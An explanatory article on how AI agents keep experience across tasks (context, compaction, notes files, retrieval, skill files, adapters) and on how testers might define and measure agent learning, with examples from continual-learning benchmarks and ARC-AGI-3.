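# Testing whether an AI agent learns: the language model, its harness and its memory

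## Where an AI agent can keep what it has experienced

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. It runs commands, reads the results and picks the next action until the task is finished. Companies use agents to repair software, query databases and operate office applications, and a single agent may work on the same code or database for weeks. Tests of whether it improves over that time can give different answers, depending on which part of the agent they examine.

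An AI agent is built around a *model*, a trained neural network that turns an input text into an output text. The model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. The *harness* is the software that builds the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output and determines what the model receives next. The harness can also save files and load them again, so an agent can handle its hundredth task very differently from its first even though the weights have not changed. A test of the model alone will not show this difference.

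### What a model does on one call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Software converts the input text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model produces new tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. The text that the model receives on a call is its *context*. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call.

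A call to a language model leaves the model unchanged. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe a model as "stateless and stochastic". Stateless means that it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into the context. Stochastic means that it samples each answer, so two calls with the same context can give different answers even if nothing has changed in between.

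A chatbot appears to remember the previous message because the software around it sends that message again. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, each request is independent, so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages with every new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same rule and adds that a developer can include earlier replies that the model never wrote. The model has no record of its own to check these replies against.

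Anthropic also offers a beta feature that stores the conversation on its servers, so that a request carries only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. The provider now does the storing instead of the developer, but the model is still stateless. Prompt caching lets a provider reuse computation when a new context begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. This makes the call cheaper but adds no information, so prompt caching isn't a form of memory in the sense relevant here.

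Within one call, the context can change the model's behaviour a great deal. For example, a model given three worked examples of converting an odd date format will usually convert a fourth date correctly. Improvement that comes from information in the context, with no change to the weights, is usually called *in-context learning*. The improvement disappears when the examples are removed.

### One turn of the agent loop

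*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a practical agent as "a model operating inside a harness". If a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, for example, the work runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context. It puts in general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current folder and finally the request. A *tool* is a piece of code that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a program that executes shell commands. In a harness with memory, saved notes may enter at this point too.
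2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call. Here it asks for the command that prints the README. This is still only text, and nothing has happened on the computer yet.
3. The harness checks that its permissions allow the command, and runs it.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and calls the model again, with the whole of the earlier text in front.
5. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Some of the calls on the way change files on disk: one edits the README, and another might save a note for next time.

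The context grows with every cycle, and a long task can fill the window. Codex then uses *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary of the conversation, which became the new input. Codex now calls a dedicated OpenAI service, whose result includes an encrypted item that users cannot read. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a milder method called context editing, which deletes old tool results and keeps the rest of the conversation.

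Compaction loses detail, and even a small loss can matter. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines an agent whose history is summarized three times in a week. A first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but vanish by the third, because it came up only once. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe a related failure in which an agent undoes a hard-won optimization after compaction because the summary left out the reason for it. Compaction settings can therefore change an agent's score even when the model stays the same.

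### The places where experience can persist

*Stored state* is everything outside the weights that survives from one task to the next. It includes things that don't look like memory, such as a folder the agent tidied yesterday, as well as things that do, such as a file of notes. The table lists the places where an agent could keep what it has experienced. Two of them last only until the session ends. Developers usually control two others, the harness's own code and the weights.

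| Place | How long it lasts | Who writes it | What the model must do to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends or the harness cuts the text | The harness, from messages, model output and tool results | Use the relevant passage among everything else in the window |
| Compacted history | Until the session ends or the next compaction | The model or a provider's service, when the harness triggers it | Work from whatever detail survived |
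| Notes and logs | Until someone deletes or overwrites the file | The model through tool calls, the harness, or a person | Ask for the file, unless the harness loads it unasked |
| Retrieved records | As long as the database keeps them | Usually the harness, after a step or a task | Often, phrase a search that finds the right record; then use it |
| Saved programs and skill files | Until someone deletes them or a change elsewhere breaks them | The model, the harness or a person | Choose the right one, then run it or follow it |
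| Harness code and prompts | Until the next revision | Developers, or in some systems an automatic procedure | Nothing special: they shape every task |
| Weights | Until the next update | A training procedure | Nothing special: they take part in every call |
| The outside world | Until someone undoes the change | The agent's own actions | Work in the altered surroundings, or look and find the change |

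An agent's context disappears completely when the session closes, and anything the agent learned but did not save is lost. Devarajan and colleagues examined a run in which they asked an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code harness running the model GPT-5.5, to add performance tracing to a genomics workflow. The agent made 50 tool calls and used 2.84 million input tokens. It discovered that the tracing software needed an extra setting to link properly and would not build under the default compiler, but it saved neither fact. Forty-nine of the 50 calls were shell calls whose output existed only in a transcript, which was lost when the session closed. A second run would have had to discover everything again.

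A notes file would have prevented that, provided that something wrote it and something later read it. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model writes and reads notes through tool calls. It calls the tool to view, create or edit a file in a memory folder, and the developer's own software performs the operation and returns the result as text. Switching the tool on also adds an instruction to the context, which tells the model to look at the memory folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context could vanish at any moment. Harnesses load some other files without a tool call. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which compares agents across several harnesses, notes that Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and that Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. Claude Code also reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself.

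When there are thousands of records, the harness can't load them all and has to search. Many systems turn each record into a list of numbers that represents its rough meaning, then fetch the records whose numbers are closest to those of the current input. In Du's example of how this fails, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago. The log may share hardly a word with the question, so the search doesn't return it to the model. Du also distinguishes three ways of deciding what goes into a store and what comes out: fixed rules, such as a summary every few turns; the model's own tool calls; and a policy trained for the purpose.

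Saved programs do more than notes, because the harness can run them without the model having to work out the steps again. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, writes code for each routine it masters and stores it under a plain-language description. A *skill file* instead contains written instructions for a kind of task, which the model interprets each time it uses them. The harnesses in *SkillBuffBench* put only the names and descriptions of skills into the context at the start of a session, so the model may not open a skill that is poorly described. Devarajan and colleagues use programs for what stays the same and skill files for what varies. In the genomics case, the missing link setting is always the same on that system, so it belongs in a program. Deciding which functions are worth tracing takes judgment, so the guidance for that goes into a skill file.

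Experience can also change the harness. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) presents Recuris, a system that leaves the model's weights fixed and revises the mechanisms the harness uses to control memory. Hou and colleagues cite Promptbreeder, in which a language model rewrites the prompts and task feedback determines which versions are kept.

The outside world is the easiest place to overlook. As Bolin remarks, a coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. That code remains even if all the agent's notes are gone. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for improvement through experience, the software-repair task opens each problem in a fresh copy of the project, so no edits carry over. The sales-forecasting task instead keeps the working folder, so an agent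 can return to data, scripts and fitted statistical models that it left there earlier.

### Changing the weights

Experience can also go into the model. Retraining all the weights is expensive, so many systems train a small *adapter* instead, most often by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a large table of weights $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, $A$ with $m$ rows and $r$ columns and $B$ with $r$ rows and $n$ columns, where $r$ is small. In the notation of *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026), the layer's output becomes

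$$h = (W_0 + AB)\,x.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $r = 32$, these contain about 262,000 numbers in total, one sixty-fourth of the 16.8 million in the full table. If the adapter is kept separate, removing it restores the original model.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared storing experience in an adapter with storing it in the context. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could adapt to it. The model solved 28.8% of tasks on average without any carried-over experience. It solved 49.4% when the harness replayed successful earlier attempts in the context and the weights stayed frozen, and 37.0% with only an adapter, which was trained to make above-average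 attempts more likely. The best combination of the two solved 51.6%.

The routes also affected behaviour differently. On the database tasks, which involved repairing faulty queries, the agent with replayed attempts increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to look at the data. The agent with only the adapter continued to check the data more often, and scored about the same (33.1% against 32.7%). These results are for one small model on sequences of 21 to 44 tasks, and the routes could well compare differently for a larger model or a longer deployment.

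Hou and colleagues describe a general trade-off between the layers. Writing to the weights takes the most resources but gives the most consistent recall. External memory takes few resources to write and is easy to inspect, but each use depends on retrieval. The agent can reach information in its context fastest, but that information is also the first to be lost.

Most models keep the same weights for as long as a given version is in service, but some are updated while in use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a deployed agent's weights by training it on its own experience, while callers keep sending messages through an ordinary chat interface. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a commercial example, in which the company turns users' interactions with its coding model into a training signal and produces new weights every five hours, so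 a user may be working with different weights from one day to the next.

### What the output depends on

All of this fits in one line:

$$\text{output} = f(\text{weights},\ \text{harness},\ \text{stored state},\ \text{input})$$

The input is the current task and the tool results returned during it. Because the model samples its answers, $f$ gives a probability for each possible output rather than a single output. For a bare model used through an interface that only passes text in and out, the weights and harness are fixed and the stored state is empty, so only the input varies. In most agents now in use, the weights are also fixed and the harness changes only when its developers release a new version, but the stored state can change after every task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses $s_n$ for the state of the harness, including memories and skills, and $\theta_n$ for the weights, each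 after $n$ updates. An update may change either or both.

Experience can affect the model's output only through its weights or its context, so the four terms share these two routes. Mirtaheri and colleagues write the model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights $\theta$ and context $c$. A note, a retrieved record or a skill file affects what the model writes only once some of its text is in $c$. A saved program can run outside the model, but something has to request the run, and the result comes back as text.

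The dependence also runs in the other direction, from output to state. In Du's notation the memory after step $t$ is

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $a_t$ the agent's action, $o_t$ what the environment returned and $r_t$ any reward. The update $U$ may add an entry, merge two or delete one. A single wrong entry can therefore spoil many later steps, since actions that rest on it produce further entries.

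Some methods improve an answer without changing any part of the agent. For example, an agent might draw 20 answers to one question and return the most common. Hou and colleagues point out that such extra computation helps with the question at hand but usually leaves the system unchanged for the next one.

### An unfamiliar database on Monday and Tuesday

One of the tasks that Asawa and colleagues built illustrates the difference. The agent answers questions about a database of Amazon products and their reviews, which has ten tables and covers three product groups. For each question, it can run up to 15 exploratory queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It gets no description of the tables, and the names are deliberately obscure. Electronics is group g2, for example, and a column called vrf marks verified purchases. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other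 two groups are in dollars.

Suppose that on Monday a user asks how many verified purchases there were of Electronics products costing more than $100. A bare model cannot reach a database, so this one has a minimal harness that runs queries and saves nothing between sessions. The model lists the tables, looks at a few rows and works out what vrf means. It filters for prices above 100, gets far too many products, realizes that prices are stored in cents, and tries again with 10,000. The harness adds each result to the context, which ends up holding everything needed to use this part of the database. The agent answers, the session closes and the harness discards the context.

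In a second version of Monday's session, the model also has a tool for writing to a notes file. Before giving its final answer, the model calls this tool to save four short facts, and the harness writes them to disk. On Tuesday the user asks how many verified purchases there are in Electronics altogether. The model starts that session with the following context.

| Part of the context | Nothing saved on Monday | Notes file loaded |
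|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer questions about a SQLite database | The same |
| Tool | Run an SQL query, at most 15 per question | The same, plus the notes tool |
| Notes | None | Electronics = group g2. Reviews are in g2_reviews. Verified purchase: vrf = 1. Electronics prices (prc) are in cents. |
| Question | How many verified purchases are there in Electronics? | The same |

Given the middle column, the model could produce the right table name only by luck. It has to explore again, which takes two or three queries according to Asawa and colleagues. Given the right-hand column, it can immediately write the correct query, which counts the rows of g2_reviews where vrf equals 1. The model's weights are the same in both cases. The notes contain facts the model can use to build the query, but not the answer to Tuesday's question.

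There are other ways to keep Monday's experience. A harness that replays history would put Monday's whole transcript in place of the notes, including the false start with the prices. With Anthropic's memory tool, the opening context would not contain the notes, and the model would make a call or two to find and open the file before it used the database. If someone had trained an adapter on Monday's session overnight, Tuesday's context could match the middle column word for word, and any improvement would have to come from the weights. Because the notes file is not tied to the model that wrote it, a different model in the harness on Wednesday would receive the same four facts.

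## Deciding what counts as learning

On Tuesday the agent with the notes file could write the right query immediately, while the agent without it had to explore the database again. People who agree on what happened in both sessions can still disagree about whether the agent with the notes learned anything. They may define learning differently, or they may share a definition but disagree about whether the notes file is part of the learner. A tester has to settle both questions before the test, because the answers determine what to measure and what to wipe between tasks.

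### Three definitions

Computer scientists most often use the definition in Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), under which a program learns from some experience $E$ if $E$ improves its performance on a class of tasks $T$, as measured by $P$. In the database example, $E$ is Monday's session, $T$ is answering questions about the Amazon data, and $P$ could be the share of correct answers or the number of exploratory queries.

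Mitchell's definition leaves all three choices to the tester, and a generous choice can make almost anything a learner. For example, a *cache* is a program that saves each question with its answer and returns that answer when the exact question is repeated. It improves if and only if $T$ contains repeated questions. The choice of $E$ also needs care. If a database administrator had typed the four facts into the notes file, the agent would have done just as well on Tuesday, but through instruction rather than its own experience. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which covers agents with fixed weights, found that none of the related systems it reviewed measured instruction and experience separately.

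Psychology textbooks usually define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, which excludes changes due to tiredness, drugs or growing up. Because the change has to last, a skill that a model picks up from examples in its context doesn't count if it vanishes when the session closes. But the change doesn't have to be an improvement. If the agent had wrongly noted on Monday that every price in the database is in cents, it would have given wrong answers about two of the three product groups all week. A psychologist could say that it had learned something false, but this wouldn't count as learning by Mitchell's definition because the agent's performance got worse.

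Learning can also be hidden at first. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and the rats made little visible progress. Once food appeared on the eleventh day, they quickly did as well as rats that had found food there from the start. A test can likewise miss what an agent has saved in its notes if none of the tasks give it a reason to use them.

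Testers of learning borrow from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Developers can reach almost any score on a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or training on enough data, so Chollet argues that the score alone is weak evidence of the ability to learn. On this view, a tester has to report both the size of a gain and how much experience produced it.

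The table applies the three definitions to four systems. The saved program in the third row counts verified purchases for a given product group and minimum price, converting dollars to cents for Electronics. In the last row, someone has trained an adapter on Monday's session.

| System | Mitchell: a better score through experience | Psychology: a lasting change in behaviour | Chollet: efficient acquisition of skill |
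|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of answers | Only if questions repeat | Yes, for questions it has met | Almost none, since one saved answer helps with no other question |
| Agent with notes | Yes, if the notes raise its score | Yes, while the file survives and the agent reads it | Can be high: four facts from one session help with many questions, though the model already knew SQL |
| Agent with saved programs | Yes, on tasks that the program fits | Yes, while the program still runs | High for questions of that form, low elsewhere unless the model adapts the program |
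| Model with updated weights | Yes, if the update raises its score | Yes, until a later update undoes the change | Depends on how many examples the update needed |

All three definitions can count the agent with notes as a learner if the learner is the whole agent. None of them counts the model alone as having learned, because its weights are the same on Tuesday as they were on Monday. Most of the argument about notes is therefore about which parts of the agent count as the learner.

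### The case for counting only the weights

AI researcher Jack Morris titled a 2025 talk *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) give the most careful defence of this position in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They call notes, retrieved records and skill files a memo, and reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the weights, an adapter or another trained part. They compare an agent with notes to a person who writes a lesson in a diary. The diary helps only if its owner thinks to open it, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere.

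An agent called Eko explores an environment and writes down techniques that work. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that removing a written technique removes the corresponding skill. The paper presents this as an advantage, because people can read and correct what Eko has learned. Xu and colleagues would treat it as evidence that the language model never had the skill.

They also offer a mathematical argument that notes can be an inefficient way to learn. Suppose a field has $k$ basic concepts, which form $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has its own correct answer. The agent has stored the answers for $n$ pairs and gets those right. For any other pair, the model must work out the answer from stored examples, and it succeeds at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the time. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

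$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha.$$

To reach an accuracy of $1-\delta$, it therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N.$$

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the agent must store at least 3,960 answers. With 200 concepts it must store 15,920. The number of examples a suitable training method needs to extract the underlying rule depends on the rule's complexity, and may be far smaller.

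The required number of stored answers depends on $\bar\alpha$. It drops to zero if the model can infer the rule from a few examples, or reads it in a note, and gets 90% of unseen pairs right. Monday's note about cents states such a rule, so the theorem doesn't count against it. Xu and colleagues accept this limit, and they have not run an experiment on a leading model with equal computing budgets for both methods. They say their claim about performance in a given field would be refuted if a system with fixed weights consistently matched an updatable one on unseen combinations, given the same experience and resources. That result would not refute their claim about where the skill resides.

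The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument for a general audience in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. Patel uses the example to argue that much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

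The analogy works better for taste than for facts. A fact like "Electronics prices are in cents" fits in a sentence, while an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys may not. But Patel reports that a model began to make good suggestions for an essay after seeing how he had rewritten an earlier paragraph, and that it lost this ability when the session ended. The context evidently contained some of his taste, and a harness that saved the rewritten paragraphs in full, instead of summarizing them, might have kept it.

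In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers the objection that a context window might one day hold an employee's first six months. His main reply is that context takes up too much memory. In Llama 3 70B, each token in the context adds 320 kilobytes of working data, while training leaves about 0.075 bits in the weights per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. He believes that this compression also helps a learner to generalize. But he concedes that weight updates have a serious drawback, because they need far more data than learning in context. Cursor's code-completion model learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. By Chollet's standard, it learns much less efficiently than the agent that wrote four notes after one session.

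In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI would speed up AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities, and remarked that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

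Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more fundamental objection in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argues that inference can do only as well as the hypotheses available to it, and that in the cases he cares about, the true hypothesis is far from any of these, however long the context. If he is right, no note would help the model reach it. Whether this applies to a given agent is an empirical question, and the agent's ordinary work may never require an idea so far from its training.

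Changing the weights doesn't guarantee useful learning either. Morris describes training a model on a 3M financial report until it could reproduce the text perfectly, but the model could do little else with the report. When asked for a poem about 3M in the 2025 fiscal year, it wrote "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped.

The boundary between context and weights is also not sharp. Dherin and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that processing an input with a context is mathematically equivalent to processing the input alone after a small, low-rank change to some of the weights. LoRA makes the same general form of change. Xu and colleagues answer a similar argument by pointing out that such an implicit update disappears when the text that caused it is removed. Their objection depends on how long the change lasts, and an agent's notes can last for years.

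### The case for counting the whole system

The model is only one component of the agent a company buys. LangChain, which sells software for building agents, says in *Continual learning for AI agents* that an agent can learn through changes to its model, its harness or the context that configures it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress.

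*Memento-Skills* (2026) presents an agent that writes and revises its own skill files, and gives the position a mathematical form:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is a possible action, and $M_t$ is the collection of skills saved by time $t$. The harness picks skill $c$ with probability $\mu$, and the model reads it and chooses action $a$ with probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$. The agent's overall behaviour $\pi$ changes because $M_t$ changes, while the model's part of the formula stays fixed.

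The saved skills raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points over a static version of the system on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and by 20.8 points on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They transferred best to new questions in subjects that the skill collection already covered. The system also contains a small trained component that selects skills, so "frozen weights" describes only its main model. If a harness kept retraining such a component on the agent's own results, Xu and colleagues would count that as real adaptation too.

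Philosophers had a similar dispute long before language-model agents existed. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and in which he writes everything he needs. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They see no good reason to treat a process outside the head differently if we would readily call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

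They don't extend this to every book a person might consult. Otto's notebook is always at hand, he can get the information easily, and he trusts it without checking. They also suggest, with less confidence, that he must have accepted the information at some point in the past. These conditions sort an agent's stored state quite well. A notes file that the harness loads at the start of every session resembles Otto's notebook, but a record that the search usually misses does not, and neither does a file that somebody adds only for the test.

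If writing down the address gave Otto a lasting belief, then an agent could learn that prices are in cents by writing it down. Xu and colleagues' diary is nearly the same object as Otto's notebook, but the two examples lead to opposite conclusions.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, the best-known critics of the argument, reply that a thing does not become part of the mind by being coupled to it. Their example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms and controls the air conditioning. The strip is closely coupled to both, but only the strip bends. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) they add that notebooks lack typical features of human memory, such as better recall for the first and last items of a list, and that written marks have meaning only because people give it to them. On this view, Otto thinks in his head and uses the notebook as a tool, and an agent's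 notes would likewise be a tool for the model.

Clark has answered that coupling alone was never supposed to be enough, and that the notebook counts because of its role in guiding what Otto does. The point about meaning is also hard to use in favour of weights, since it is just as unclear whether the numbers in a trained network have any meaning of their own. Adams and Aizawa don't deny that Otto reaches the museum, and this matters most for a tester. Someone who agrees with them can still measure how much better an agent performs with its notes, and credit the improvement to the agent and its notes together.

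### Measuring improvement without taking sides

Asawa (2026) takes this practical approach in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about Continual Learning Bench. A test should be able to measure improvement wherever the agent keeps its experience. Asawa prefers weight updates as a research direction, but the benchmark doesn't depend on that preference. It measures whether earlier tasks improved performance on later ones, so the tasks must have something in common. A series of unrelated problems from a mathematics competition would show little about learning, because solving one need not help with the next.

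A neutral tester still has to record what changed. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts existing systems by whether experience updates the model's weights, an external memory or both. Its own method trains the model on stored experience and also determines when to remove the external records, so a lesson may be stored in a file at first and in the weights later.

The three positions imply different tests. A tester who counts only weights would let the agent gain experience, delete everything it had saved and test it again. If the weights are frozen, this returns the agent to where it started, and any difference in results is due to chance or to a change left in the outside world, so the test is informative only if some trained part has changed. A tester who counts the whole system would leave the notes in place and make sure that the harness loads and searches them as it does for real users. A neutral tester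 would compare the agent with a copy that carries nothing over, and report the difference and which parts changed.

Xu and colleagues propose a design that could serve all three. Over several sessions, an agent sees concepts only in isolation, and then it gets questions that combine them. The tester compares four versions built on the same model: one retrieves past episodes, one retrieves written rules, one trains on its experience, and one does both retrieval and training. The tester scores each version with its notes available and again with the relevant ones withheld, under equal budgets.

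### A dispute over the name of a test

Reviewers faced these differences when Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) submitted *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The paper introduces MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests for agents with memory, and calls one of the abilities it measures "test-time learning". In one task, the agent receives a long series of labelled examples, such as messages from bank customers with their categories, and must then label new messages.

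One reviewer called the name "a bit of a misnomer", because the agent is only learning from a long history. Hu and colleagues replied that the agent must work out a pattern and apply it to messages it has never seen, whereas looking up a fact only requires returning something stored. They agreed that a full test would alternate between attempts, feedback and updates to memory, but they had split theirs into a study phase and an exam phase to make the results easier to reproduce.

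Another reviewer asked how the models performed without any examples. Adding examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.6 to 82.0 on the classification tasks and from 6.1 to 15.1 on film recommendations. The conference accepted the paper, although the area chair, who weighs the reviews, acknowledged the new baseline but still listed as a weakness that the task was "more about retrieval from long histories than genuine online learning".

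The large gain is learning by Mitchell's definition, but the psychologists' definition also requires that something survive the session, and someone who counts only changes to the weights would not call it learning. Part of the gain may come from the examples showing which labels are allowed. The bank dataset has 77 categories, so guessing among them would give about 1.3%, and the model's score of 0.6 without examples suggests that it lacked this information. Much of the result may also come from copying the label of a similar message, since the same model scored 75.4 when a simple word-matching search supplied only a handful of passages. "Labels new messages better after seeing labelled examples" would have been a less disputable description than "test-time learning".

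### Four claims that need different evidence

The table lists, from weakest to strongest, four claims a tester can make that are narrower than "the agent learns". A *fresh instance* is a new example of a kind of task the agent has seen before, and no saved answer fits it. A *held-out task* is a task of a kind the agent never saw while gathering experience.

| Claim | Database example | Evidence needed |
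|---|---|---|
| It retains information | A week later, the agent can report that Electronics prices are in cents | Correct recall in a new session, with the old context gone |
| It handles a repeated task more cheaply | It answers Monday's question again with fewer queries | The same task twice, with equal or better accuracy and a lower total cost, including the cost of reading notes |
| It handles fresh instances better | It answers a new question about Electronics prices more accurately or with fewer queries | New questions whose answers are nowhere in the stored state, compared with the same agent without its experience |
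| It handles held-out tasks better | It finds its way faster around another company's database, with different tables and names | Several kinds of task that were absent from its experience, with the same comparison |

A cache can make the claim about repeated tasks true, but not the one about fresh instances. Evidence for a stronger claim doesn't necessarily establish the weaker ones. A model with updated weights may answer new questions better without being able to state the facts behind them. An agent may answer fresh questions more accurately but cost more to run, because it reads a long notes file each time.

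Retention is a particularly poor guide to the rest. Asawa describes an agent that had a notepad but still dismissed relevant definitions because they seemed to come from a different study. Keeping a detailed record can even cause errors. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, agents tend to follow successful past attempts closely and can go wrong when the situation changes slightly. Many systems therefore try to extract general lessons from these attempts, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often benefit from individual past episodes without reliably turning them into lasting, reusable abstractions. Agents that could choose what to do with their memories kept the episodes by default and outperformed agents that had to condense them.

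Whether a task is a fresh instance or a held-out task depends on how the tester groups the tasks. Suppose the agent has answered questions about prices and about review dates, but never one about both. A question about how many expensive products received reviews last year could count as a fresh instance of a database question or as a held-out combination of two skills. The tester has to decide which before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the grouping that supports the stronger claim.

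## Fixing what exactly is being tested

After choosing a claim to test, a tester still has to specify which system it is about. In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra twice on the same unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in the other. Its weights were the same, but the two tests used different software to carry its earlier work from one move to the next. The claim "GPT-6 Astra can learn new games" is therefore too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the software used with the model.

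The *system under test* is the exact combination of model, harness, tools and starting stored state that a score describes. If a tester measures an agent in May and again in June, and its developers release a new harness in between, the agent may do better in June because of the new harness, without having learned anything.

### Five places to draw the line

The table lists five possible units, from the smallest to the largest.

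| Unit | Question it answers | What its score cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a minimal interface | How do models compare when each has the same plain connection to the task? | How well a model does in the software its customers use |
| Model with its maker's context management | How well does the model do with the features its maker designed for keeping earlier work? | Whether a lead over another model comes from the weights or from those features |
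| Model with a general agent harness | How well does this pairing handle a task that its developers did not prepare it for? | How the model would do in another harness, or in a later version of this one |
| Model with a harness built for the test | How high can a system score when people design it for this kind of task? | How it would do on other kinds of task |
| Deployed product with its accumulated stored state | What can this customer's agent do today? | What a new customer would get |

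Even the smallest unit includes a minimal harness, because a model can't press a key in a game by itself.

With a general harness, it is hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of long business tasks, treats Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI each as a unit with its maker's models. It notes that Claude models were trained with awareness of the format for skill files, which may help them when instructions come in that format. Running every model in the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since one model may have been trained for that harness.

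Harnesses also change faster than models. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), an update can alter the available tools, the handling of context or the rule for ending a task while the model stays the same. A tester measuring learning over several weeks has to prevent such updates or record them.

The largest unit is the only one that includes months of real experience. If the database agent has served one company since spring, its notes and saved programs are part of what the company relies on. To reproduce the agent's score, another tester needs a copy of those files from before the test, because the test will change them.

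### Games without instructions

The most instructive dispute about these units concerns ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra got its two scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, launched it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

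Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 form the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models through their makers' servers. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a competition.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with people's. Ten members of the public tried each game. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent completes the level in $a_l$, its score for that level is

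$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level that it doesn't complete counts as zero. Later levels weigh more, so the score for a game with $n$ levels is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}.$$

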